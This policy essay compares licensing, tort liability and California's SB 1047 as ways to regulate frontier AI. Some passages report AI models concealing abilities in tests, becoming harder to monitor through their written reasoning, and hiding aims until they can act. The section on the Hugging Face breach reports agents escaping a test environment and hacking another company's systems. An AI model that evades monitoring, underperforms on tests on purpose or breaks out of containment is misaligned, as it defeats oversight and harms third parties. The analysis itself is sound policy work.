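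If the law lets a model stay on sale until the regulator proves it dangerous, those 20 models stay on sale, and so do all the models nobody has had time to test, one in ten of which is dangerous. The regulator would struggle to prove its case in court even against the 125 flagged models, because 45 of them, more than a third, are safe.

If the developer has to prove that a model is safe, an untested model stays off the market, and even a model that passes a test may not qualify for a license. Suppose the law tolerates one chance in a thousand that a licensed model is dangerous. A model would have to pass three tests of this quality to get close to that figure, and only if the tests' errors were unrelated. They probably would be related, since a model that conceals an ability in one test may conceal it in the next. The developer would then need other kinds of evidence, which it is better placed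 than the regulator to find because it knows how it built the model.

Requiring models to pass three tests would also delay some safe ones, about 14% if each test wrongly flags 5% of them. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous also depends heavily on the assumed share of dangerous models, which nobody can check. If half of all frontier models were dangerous, a model that passed one test would still have a 17% chance of being dangerous.

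American drug law shifted the burden of proof in stages, after two disasters. In 1937 a company checked a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity, and the medicine killed more than 100 people. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety, but a drug could still go on sale if the FDA did not object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer who handled the application for thalidomide, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for more data. After the drug caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries, Congress changed the law in 1962 to lengthen the review period to 180 days, require companies to show that their drugs worked, and make the FDA's explicit approval necessary. An AI licensing law would also have to settle whether explicit approval is necessary, because an understaffed agency will let almost everything through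 if applications are approved by default when the deadline passes.

### Can anyone judge a safety case?

Drug regulators can demand proof because they know what counts as proof. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, doubts that regulators would know this for AI. In an article quoted in *Certified Safe*, he and Carson Ezell argue that approval works in a "world of large samples and well-defined risks", and that AI fits this description poorly. A drug trial can follow thousands of patients and count the heart attacks. A tester can put a million questions to a model, but there is no long record of AI accidents to show what its behaviour in tests predicts. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that regulators may write their standards around the worst harm they have seen so far.

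*Certified Safe* supports licensing but largely accepts these doubts, which are hard to dismiss. It gives its most serious rating to the problems of listing everything a safe model must do and showing that a particular model does it. Without much more research, either problem could make the scheme fail.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the research has not caught up. In October METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. The company had argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. But it did not think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment. So outsiders can judge such a case, at least well enough to find its weak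 arguments. Its strongest argument was that the models had limited ability, and that argument will weaken as developers build more capable ones.

In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the newest ones are becoming harder to monitor. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and overseers can read it for signs of trouble. The newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have more control over what it shows when they do. The institute found that other methods cannot yet fully replace this monitoring. A safety case that relies on it is therefore less convincing than it would have been a year earlier.

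Under the scientists' proposal, developers bear the burden of proof, so the authority must refuse a licence if a developer's case is unconvincing. If no developer of a sufficiently capable model can make a convincing case, the law in effect bans such models until one can. Russell accepted this in his Senate testimony, but a legislator who votes for licensing as a moderate alternative to a ban may not expect it.

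An authority that cannot judge the evidence may be tempted to let the developer do it. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some certification work on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, Boeing's employees did much of the assessment of MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a fault in a single sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to *Certified Safe*, Boeing had also persuaded the FAA to exempt it from one requirement and had concealed what it knew about unsafe systems. In 2021 the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a fraud charge.

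*Certified Safe* still treats the FAA as a model, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. That figure excludes the 737 MAX crashes, which happened in Indonesia and Ethiopia, and the January 2025 collision over Washington, which killed 67 people. Flying is still extremely safe, partly because of certification. But the plan also suggests saving staff by passing much of the work to applicants, including automated tests supplied by "more trusted developers", and this looks a lot like the arrangement that failed at Boeing.

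Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies have good reason to behave well in front of the FDA, because their future profits depend on getting new drugs approved. AI developers would have a similar incentive, which may help a regulator, because their models soon go out of date and they would need approval for new ones. Aircraft manufacturers seek approval for new designs much less often, which may be part of why Boeing took the risk.

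### Staff, rivals and escape routes

The FAA's certification service employs more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other experts. An AI agency would struggle to match that, since only about 5% of people with AI doctorates in the United States work in government. Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators could verify what developers tell them, even for a register. A summary of their work, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, estimates that it would take months or years to establish a licensing agency with workable standards.

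*Certified Safe* replies that a high threshold would produce only a few applications at a time, so a small staff could handle them with help from academic consultants. This argument was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now, given Epoch AI's projections of how many models will cross the threshold.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that regulators start with broad principles, watch closely how companies follow them, and make the rules more specific over time. They assume that regulators can judge whether a company's precautions are adequate more easily than they can write detailed rules. An official who could not build a safe model may still notice a flaw in the argument that one is safe. The drawback is that developers would not know in advance exactly what would satisfy the agency.

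In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. Critics suspected that OpenAI, a market leader, wanted the state to keep out its rivals. They feared regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Anderljung and colleagues warn that capture is more likely when officials know much less than the companies do. They suggest rotating officials between posts and making them wait before taking jobs in the industry. Both measures are sensible, but the agency will find it even harder to hire experts if it delays their access to the best-paid jobs in their field.

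Licences can favour large companies even without lobbying. Guha and colleagues point out that even a register, if burdensome, would concentrate AI development in large organisations. *Certified Safe* adds that frequent applicants tend to get faster approvals, but it treats the problem as minor because anyone who can spend $100 million on training can probably afford to apply, and the government could subsidise the rest. That addresses the fees but not the delay, and a six-month wait does far more damage to a start-up whose only model is under review than to a company already selling five.

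As the FDA gained experience, its median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But a frontier AI model delayed by 11 months could fall well behind its competitors, including foreign ones. *Certified Safe* lists the threat to America's lead among its most serious unsolved problems, and similar worries have shaped policy. A Hoover Institution paper notes that a June 2026 executive order on voluntary model testing rules out any reading of it as authority for mandatory licensing.

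A more basic difficulty is that an American agency cannot stop a company in China from training a model. If that company publishes the weights, anyone can download the model and try to remove its safeguards. The agency could forbid American businesses to offer it, but that would do little to stop a criminal from using a private copy. Licensing would still cover the developers the agency can regulate, including some of the world's most advanced, and could stop them from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. It would therefore do more to delay the spread of a dangerous ability than to prevent it.

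A delay is useful if people use the time to build other defenses. Anderljung and colleagues want companies that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, which would help whichever model an attacker used. Guha and colleagues go further and suggest that controlling the materials for biological weapons might achieve more than controlling AI models, since much of the information is already in libraries and on the internet. Their argument is strong for models that repeat published facts but weaker for models that can help a novice fix laboratory work that goes wrong. They also warn that burdens on open models would slow the outside research that regulators rely on for much of their knowledge.

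The compute threshold would cause problems even if every developer were honest and based in the country. *Certified Safe* cites a forecast that the cost of a model with the abilities implied by 10²⁶ operations would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to about $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. As the cost fell, the agency would want to raise the threshold to limit its workload, but also to lower it to keep catching dangerous models.

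Some companies would also keep their models just below the threshold. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower ones that fell under the limit. Basing the threshold on test scores would not solve this, since a developer could adjust a model to score low on the tests while keeping its abilities.

*Certified Safe* suggests several thresholds, so that modest projects would only have to be reported and the largest would go through the whole process. Most small developers would avoid the cost of a full application. The agency would still have to test some of the cheaper models as their abilities caught up with those of more expensive ones.

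## How would liability make developers more careful, and where does it fail?

A licensing agency has to decide in advance which models to examine and what evidence to accept. Liability leaves those decisions to the developer, which knows more about its own model than any official does, and makes the developer pay if the model hurts people. Liability also needs no compute threshold or new agency. Developers already face some liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung pointed out in Lawfare that existing American law requires a company to take reasonable care not to injure anyone, or damage the property of anyone, it foreseeably puts at risk.

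### What a precaution is worth to the firm

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, set out the standard analysis in two 1984 papers, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* and *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*. A firm that must pay for the harm it causes will treat that harm as a business expense. It multiplies the cost of a possible accident by its probability and buys any precaution that costs less than the payments it expects to avoid. If those payments match the harm, the firm buys exactly the precautions that are worth their cost to society, and no official has to work out which ones those are.

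Negligence law involves a similar comparison. In the version that the American judge Learned Hand made famous in 1947, a firm has failed to take reasonable care if it left out a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < (chance of harm without it − chance with it) × size of the harm

Juries rarely do the sum. California's standard instruction just asks them what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation.

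A hypothetical developer can spend $50 million on better safeguards before it releases a model, cutting the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.2%. The expected harm falls from $100 million to $20 million. That $80 million reduction is more than the safeguards cost, so the developer should buy them, and it is negligent under Hand's test if it doesn't.

If the developer can pay the whole $10 billion, both kinds of liability work. The safeguards save it $80 million in expected damages under strict liability. Under negligence they save it the full $100 million, because a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the disasters that still happen.

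Now suppose that victims can collect only $2 billion before the money runs out. Under strict liability, buying the safeguards cuts the developer's expected payments from $20 million to $4 million. That $16 million saving is less than the $50 million the safeguards cost, so the developer doesn't buy them. Negligence gives it a slightly stronger incentive to buy them, but still not enough.

| | Developer can pay $10 billion | Developer can pay $2 billion |
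|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Saves $80 million, so it buys the safeguards | Saves $16 million, so it declines |
| Negligence | Saves $100 million, so it buys the safeguards | Saves $20 million, so it declines |

Under strict liability, this developer has a financial incentive to take care only if a court could take at least $6.25 billion from it, while under negligence $5 billion is enough. If the amount a court could take is between those figures, a firm is more careful under negligence, even though negligence sounds more lenient.

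In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, defends negligence liability partly on the grounds that it makes developers more careful. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a 2% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe and chooses between three safety programmes. A basic programme costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and cuts it to 0.1%. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive programme.

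The arithmetic supports this only for the advanced programme. Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, which costs it $60 million including expected damages. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose that instead, because $50 million would then buy complete protection from liability. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer would return to the basic one, because the comprehensive programme costs twice what it could expect to lose in court if it took no precautions.

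Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its executives that following the best available practice offers some protection from ruin. Strict liability removes that assurance, and the decision may pass to people who worry less about the risk.

How much this matters depends on how rich developers are. By late 2026 investors valued the largest ones at hundreds of billions of dollars or more, so either rule should lead them to buy the $50 million safeguards. Some have already paid sums of roughly the right size. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors who accused it of pirating their books to train Claude.

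But a company's valuation overstates what victims could collect after a disaster, because it reflects the profits that investors expect, and they would then expect far less. The possible harm may also grow with the company. Suppose a court could collect $500 billion from a developer whose model might do $5 trillion of damage, with the same probabilities as in the first example. A precaution would prevent $40 billion of expected harm but save the developer at most $5 billion, so the developer would refuse it if it cost $10 billion. And as computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will be able to train models that only the largest companies can afford today, and some of them will have few assets for a court to take.

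### Proving who did it

Shavell's other worry was that a firm may never face a lawsuit, because its victims don't know who harmed them or don't notice the harm. There is some evidence of this for AI. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that two of the three had not noticed. Three cases are too few to give a rate. But if only one victim in three sued, even a fully solvent developer would decline the $50 million safeguards in the first example, because they would save it only about $27 million under strict liability and $33 million under negligence.

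A victim who sues has to prove causation, which under negligence means proving that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the injury. If a company skipped two weeks of safety testing and its model later gave a patient dangerous advice, the patient would have to show that the extra testing would have revealed the problem and that the company would then have fixed it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks this will often be impossible because AI models are opaque, and he counts that as a reason for strict liability.

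Ramakrishnan replies that courts have dealt with such problems before. When a manufacturer leaves out a warning, nobody can prove that customers would have read it, so courts often presume that they would have. A federal appeals court went further in 1998, holding that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, the jury could infer that the negligence caused it. Judges tend to require less proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. How much proof they will require from someone injured by a chatbot is still largely a guess, because the first substantial group of lawsuits over such models has only recently reached the courts.

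Opacity is less of a problem when the model has obviously gone wrong. Anat Lior of Drexel University made this point in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) with the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault without examining the software. Ramakrishnan wants courts to adopt a similar rule for AI in general. If a chatbot urges a teenager to commit suicide, the jury could find the developer negligent on that evidence alone. The rule would help much less when a chatbot gives a plausible but mistaken diagnosis, because good doctors also make such mistakes.

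The need for proof can also encourage developers to release models in riskier ways. If a criminal uses a model through the developer's own website, the developer's logs may show it. If the developer has published the weights, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the criminal used. A developer worried only about lawsuits might therefore prefer to publish the weights. Under negligence, doing so without good reason would at least count against the developer in court, but strict liability has nothing to offset this incentive.

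Safety testing raises a similar problem. If a developer tests for a danger and finds it, a plaintiff's lawyer may later show the results to a jury, perhaps to seek punitive damages, which courts award to punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. The developer can also use its testing to show that it was careful, but it may still decide that it is safer not to test. Although Ramakrishnan's article defends negligence law, it calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and concludes that officials or independent experts must check whether developers are investigating the risks. Shavell concluded in 1984 that liability and regulation usually work better together than either does alone, and Bengio and colleagues present liability as one measure alongside others, including safety cases and evaluations with consequences.

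### When someone else does the harm

Many of the harms that worry the scientists would involve a criminal as well as a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a digital wallet and empties it. If developers were strictly liable for everything their models helped cause, the model's developer would owe the wallet's owner the stolen money. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would accept that, and it does seem absurd, because the model only taught programming, as a good textbook does.

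The more serious objection is that liability can lead developers to refuse people who would have used the model well. Suppose a developer is deciding whether its chatbot should answer questions about safe doses of a common painkiller. Most people who ask want to avoid an overdose, and a few want to take one. A developer that has to pay for every overdose, but earns almost nothing from each accident it prevents, will make the chatbot refuse too often. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if answering was unreasonable.

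Weil would address this by subsidizing the kinds of AI development that benefit people who don't pay for it. But a general subsidy would not change the chatbot's answers, because the company would receive the money whether or not the chatbot discussed painkillers. To change them, a subsidy would have to reward particular answers to particular people, and it is hard to see which agency could run it. Ramakrishnan's argument is stronger on this point.

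Negligence law leaves open how much care a developer owes when others misuse its model. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, has argued that only specific applications should create liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls the view that developers should owe no duty of care indefensible, and cites a Florida Supreme Court ruling that whoever holds anthrax has a duty to guard it against theft and criminal use. A developer that stores a dangerous model carelessly is in much the same position.

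Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge. The province alleges that the company could have prevented the attack by warning the police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. Negligence lawyers are familiar with this kind of claim, which concerns what a company should have done about one customer. A developer that has published its model's weights has no such customer to watch, so a victim would have to argue that publishing them was itself careless.

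### Who decides what is reasonable?

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its model, and the industry is still working out what careful companies do. If no developer takes a certain precaution, each can cite the others' practice in its own defense.

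Judges don't have to accept that defence. In 1932 a federal appeals court found the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tugs didn't carry radios. Radios were available and their use was well understood, but for a frontier model, the plaintiff's expert may be unable to name a precaution that would have worked. Calo is still fairly hopeful, because negligence law has pushed companies towards better computer security, where standards were once vague as well. Legislators could also set a standard and give a safe harbour to developers that meet it.

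Cohen and colleagues advise companies that plan to weaken a model's safeguards for a test to first record their assessment of the risk, the containment they are relying on and who approved the decision, because such a record can be an effective defence. This incentive would lead some companies to think harder about the decision, but others would only improve their record-keeping.

Weil sees a deeper problem, which is that negligence depends on whether someone was careful enough while doing something, not on whether they should have been doing it at all. Economists illustrate this with a driver who takes the long way to the shops because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but a driver who stays alert the whole way has not been negligent. If a model does something that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, Weil argues, a court cannot identify a precaution the developer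 failed to take, so the developer owes nothing.

Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law. Courts can find that releasing a product was itself careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court confirmed this in 2014, when it held that a company is negligent if it sells a drug it should know is too dangerous for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, though a lawyer who expected that argument to work would presumably have tried it. The defendants all said that they had taken reasonable precautions. This is modest evidence, since there have been few cases and most concern chatbots talking to vulnerable people.

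The clause on unpredictable systems that Bengio and colleagues added in 2024 treats the harm such systems cause as one kind of foreseeable and preventable harm, so a victim would still have to show that the developer could have prevented it. In one sense the developer always could, because it can decline to deploy a model it cannot predict. The clause therefore treats the decision to deploy as a possible fault, which is still a form of negligence. Ramakrishnan believes courts already recognise this form, in which case the clause mostly restates the law. If Weil is right that they don't, it would change the law a good deal.

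No developer can fully predict how a frontier model will behave, so the clause might apply to all of them and could in practice come close to strict liability. That would depend largely on whether a developer could defend itself by showing that the benefits of deployment justified the risk, which the scientists don't address.

The scientists' separate demand that governments hold developers liable if their safety claims are later falsified goes further, because a developer might make a claim in good faith, after careful work, and still have to pay when it turned out to be wrong. This is most like a warranty. A company that sells a watch as waterproof to 50 metres has to replace one that leaks at 20, however well it runs its factory. Developers would respond by claiming as little as possible, so the demand works only if they must also make a convincing safety case, as the scientists propose.

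### Strict liability, punitive damages and insurance

Some harms would be too large for a company to compensate. Weil, writing in Noema, gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and beyond that point the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm. Liability may also fail when harm comes much later. If someone misuses a stolen model ten years from now, the company that failed to guard it may no longer exist, and the executives who saved money on security will already have collected their bonuses.

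Strict liability is the simplest of the proposed fixes. The Future of Life Institute called for applying it to general-purpose AI in its 2023 policy brief. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with keeping a tiger or blasting with dynamite, activities that courts class as abnormally dangerous and subject to strict liability. Keith Porcaro made a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* after the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face.

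Strict liability would spare victims from proving carelessness, and it would make a developer consider whether to release a model, as well as how. But a firm still can't pay more than its assets are worth, as the first example shows, and the painkiller problem returns. Dynamite also differs from AI because the person who sets off the charge usually gets most of the benefit, while a general-purpose model may help millions of people who pay its developer little or nothing.

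Product liability is a possible compromise. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, favours it because it focuses more on defects in the product, which a court can examine, than on the developer's practices, which are often hidden. In 2025 a federal court in Florida ruled that a chatbot was a product for this purpose, and from December 2026 a new EU directive will make it easier to claim compensation for defective AI software. But product liability applies only to things that a company sells or distributes, so it would not cover a model stolen from a developer's servers or one that the developer uses only internally. The scientists worry about both.

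Weil proposes punitive damages to address the problem that a developer could go bankrupt before paying for all the harm it caused. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate, so courts should charge developers for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

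Suppose a flaw in a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and the developer could pay at most $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million, so it leaves $900 million out of its calculations. If the same flaw has a 5% chance of causing a small accident first, a court could make up the difference by adding $18 billion in punitive damages to the compensation for that accident. The developer could afford this, and would have a strong reason to find the flaw before anyone got hurt.

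But if the small accident did $100 million of damage, the punitive award would be 180 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of more than about nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. Weil acknowledges in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law greatly limits punitive damages and would have to change. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened, and the two sides' experts would offer figures that differed by a factor of a thousand.

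Weil also accepts a subtler objection: a company might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the catastrophe any less likely, and everyone would lose the warning those accidents provide. Weil wants the size of the award to depend on how closely the two risks are linked, so that a company gains most by fixing whatever would cause both. Weil concedes that the scheme can still deter only large disasters that tend to follow smaller, more likely ones. Loss of control may not fit that pattern. Bengio and colleagues warn that an advanced system might behave differently during evaluation, and a system that hid its aims until it could act on them would produce few small accidents to sue over.

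Compulsory insurance addresses the shortage of money, and nuclear power is the usual model. A 1957 federal law requires the owner of an American nuclear plant to buy as much private insurance as the market offers, now about $500 million for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what to do for the victims.

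Mandatory insurance could give the developer in the first example, which has only $2 billion, a reason to buy the safeguards. Suppose the law required it to insure against the full $10 billion. A fair premium would be $100 million without the safeguards and $20 million with them, so the developer would spend $50 million on safeguards to save $80 million. This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguards are any good. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way and the developer won't buy them. Insurers would therefore have to inspect AI companies and judge their safety cases, the same task that a licensing agency would find so difficult.

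Insurers also set prices from past losses, and frontier AI has a short record. Ramakrishnan adds that people can misuse a general-purpose model in so many ways that the risk is hard to insure at all. A common fund might encourage developers to monitor one another, since each would pay for the others' accidents, but a few AI companies would be sharing a risk that reactor owners spread over more than 90 reactors. If the law capped developers' liability as it does for nuclear power, they would again have no financial reason to prevent damage above the cap.

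Weil's framework combines strict liability, insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for one of his talks. He has argued since 2024, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, that liability should be the main tool for governing AI. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung would instead use it mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. The joint paper by Bengio, Hinton, Russell and their colleagues is closer to this second view and asks for none of Weil's three measures.

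### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in which the company had reduced their safeguards, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Nobody at OpenAI told them to. The company can easily afford to pay for the damage and has admitted that the agents were its own. That removes two of the usual obstacles to a lawsuit, but the remaining ones are substantial.

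| Who could sue | On what basis | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Federal hacking law, for damages | A person may need to have intended the access |
| Hugging Face | Negligence | Courts rarely compensate purely financial losses |
| Hugging Face | Product liability | OpenAI was using the agents itself and had not sold them |
| A non-profit organisation | California's unfair competition law, for a court order | It must show that it suffered an injury of its own |
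| State attorneys general | Consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws | They would have to fit an AI agent's conduct into laws written for people |

Under strict liability, Hugging Face would only have to prove its losses and show that the agents caused them. An online proposal, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, would treat the breach as if OpenAI itself had done the hacking, and where a law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. Bot Mutiny describes a complaint in the California case that apparently offers some evidence on that question. The complaint cites a finding by METR that some agents' written reasoning showed they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical".

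In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would probably have good evidence of carelessness. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards on agents it was testing for hacking ability. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests two days later, shortly before the breach. If that is true, the company will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. OpenAI may give a different account. An essay in Lawfare noted that the company's disclosure did not describe the failure as negligence.

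Hugging Face seems to have lost mainly time and money, and negligence law covers purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps a "remedial black-hole problem", because a developer can be plainly careless and still owe nothing. Under the proposed solution, courts would require developers to take care that their agents don't do things that would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them, such as breaking into a company's computers.

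The federal hacking statute allows a victim to claim for financial loss. Cohen and colleagues think that running a capable model with its safeguards off and some connection to outside networks could count as recklessness. But the provision they rely on covers reckless damage only if someone accessed a computer intentionally. The precedents they cite are the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program spread across university and military networks, and a lawsuit against Porsche over a remote software update that damaged cars. In both cases, someone chose to send software into other people's machines. OpenAI, by contrast, meant its agents to stay in the test environment, and no court has yet decided how to measure intent when the intruder is an AI system.

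Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim. The state's hacking law, for example, applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, so OpenAI can argue that it did not know of any such access, without relying on the agents' autonomy.

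The one lawsuit over the breach will test that argument. On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access either knowingly or through "willful blindness", according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). It also alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

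LASST is seeking a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI to access other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. It could matter more to OpenAI than a modest sum of money, because a company that violates such an order can be in contempt of court. But LASST has to show that the breach injured LASST itself, and the injury it claims is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public instead of doing other work.

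Hugging Face would have no such difficulty, but it has not sued. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents did and $100 million worth of computing power, so that researchers could build better defences, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, attributed Hugging Face's inaction to unspecified "structural reasons". More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, so other cases may follow. If they don't, and the judge decides that a few dozen hours of staff time is not enough of an injury, courts may never rule on whether OpenAI was at fault for the breach.

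## What would California's SB 1047 have required?

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required frontier AI developers to plan for catastrophes before training a model and to check whether the model could cause one before releasing it. Legislators rewrote State Senator Scott Wiener's bill several times before passing it in late August 2024. The bill would have given California's Attorney General a law specifically about frontier AI developers. State attorneys general who want to act on the Hugging Face breach have to use laws that weren't written with AI in mind.

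### Which models and which harms

The duties would have applied to any "covered model", meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost themselves, using the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a company with cheap chips of its own could not have avoided the duties by citing its lower costs. The state's Government Operations Agency would have had to update the operations threshold by January 2027 and every year after that. It could not have changed the $100 million threshold, which would have risen only with inflation.

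A company could also become a developer by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data. If the company used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning, the result was a new covered model and the duties fell on that company. Otherwise, the original developer stayed responsible for "derivatives", such as copies of its model that somebody else had adapted or built into other software.

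In *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislative staff doubted that any developer could guarantee so much. According to a leaked and possibly unreliable specification, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning began to change its models' behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on about 65 million times less data than the original training used could therefore alter a model, and the original developer would have had to answer for further training of up to nearly a third of the original amount.

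In August legislators added the $10 million floor to protect people who adapt open models, but it left a gap. Under the bill's literal wording, a copy fine-tuned for $2 million would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative. A court could probably still have held the original developer responsible, because the original model was covered and the developer's safety plan had to address later modifications.

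The bill was aimed at four kinds of "critical harm":

- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and causes mass casualties.
- A model carries out cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for them, and the attacks cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.
- A model acting with little human oversight causes harm on the same scale, through conduct that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it.
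- Something else happens that is comparably grave for public safety and security.

Legislators gave no number for "mass casualties", and the last category is vague, but they were more careful with the exceptions. A developer would not have been responsible if its model only repeated information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A model that pieced together a weapon from obscure virology papers would not have qualified just because a virologist, rather than an ordinary person, could have found the papers. An earlier draft counted only harm that would have been significantly more difficult to cause without the model. The Assembly committee's staff pointed out that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the maker could have stabbed people just as easily without the robot.

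### The developer's duties

Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by expert and well-funded attackers. It would also have needed the ability to promptly shut down the training run, the model and every derivative under its control. The shutdown requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which addressed a common fear among open-source developers that they would have to build a kill switch into everything they released.

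The developer would then have had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would test for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how the tests accounted for later changes to the model (such as someone removing its safeguards), and what would lead it to shut the model down. The bill prescribed no particular test or passing score, but it required commitments specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company had kept them. The company would have had to put senior staff in charge of compliance and publish the protocol, redacting only what was necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. The Attorney General could have asked to see the redacted parts.

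More duties applied before a developer released a model or used it internally for anything other than training, reasonable testing or complying with the law. A company therefore could not avoid them by keeping its best model private and using it to design products. The developer had to assess whether the model could reasonably cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make sure that people could trace the model's actions back to that model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not use or release the model.

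After release, the developer had three recurring obligations:

- **Audits.** From January 2026, it had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report, again with limited redactions. It did not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.
- **Statements of compliance.** Within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and every year afterwards, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement to the Attorney General. The statement had to include an assessment of the risk that the company could follow its own protocol and still fail to prevent a critical harm.
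- **Incident reports.** The developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own, if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

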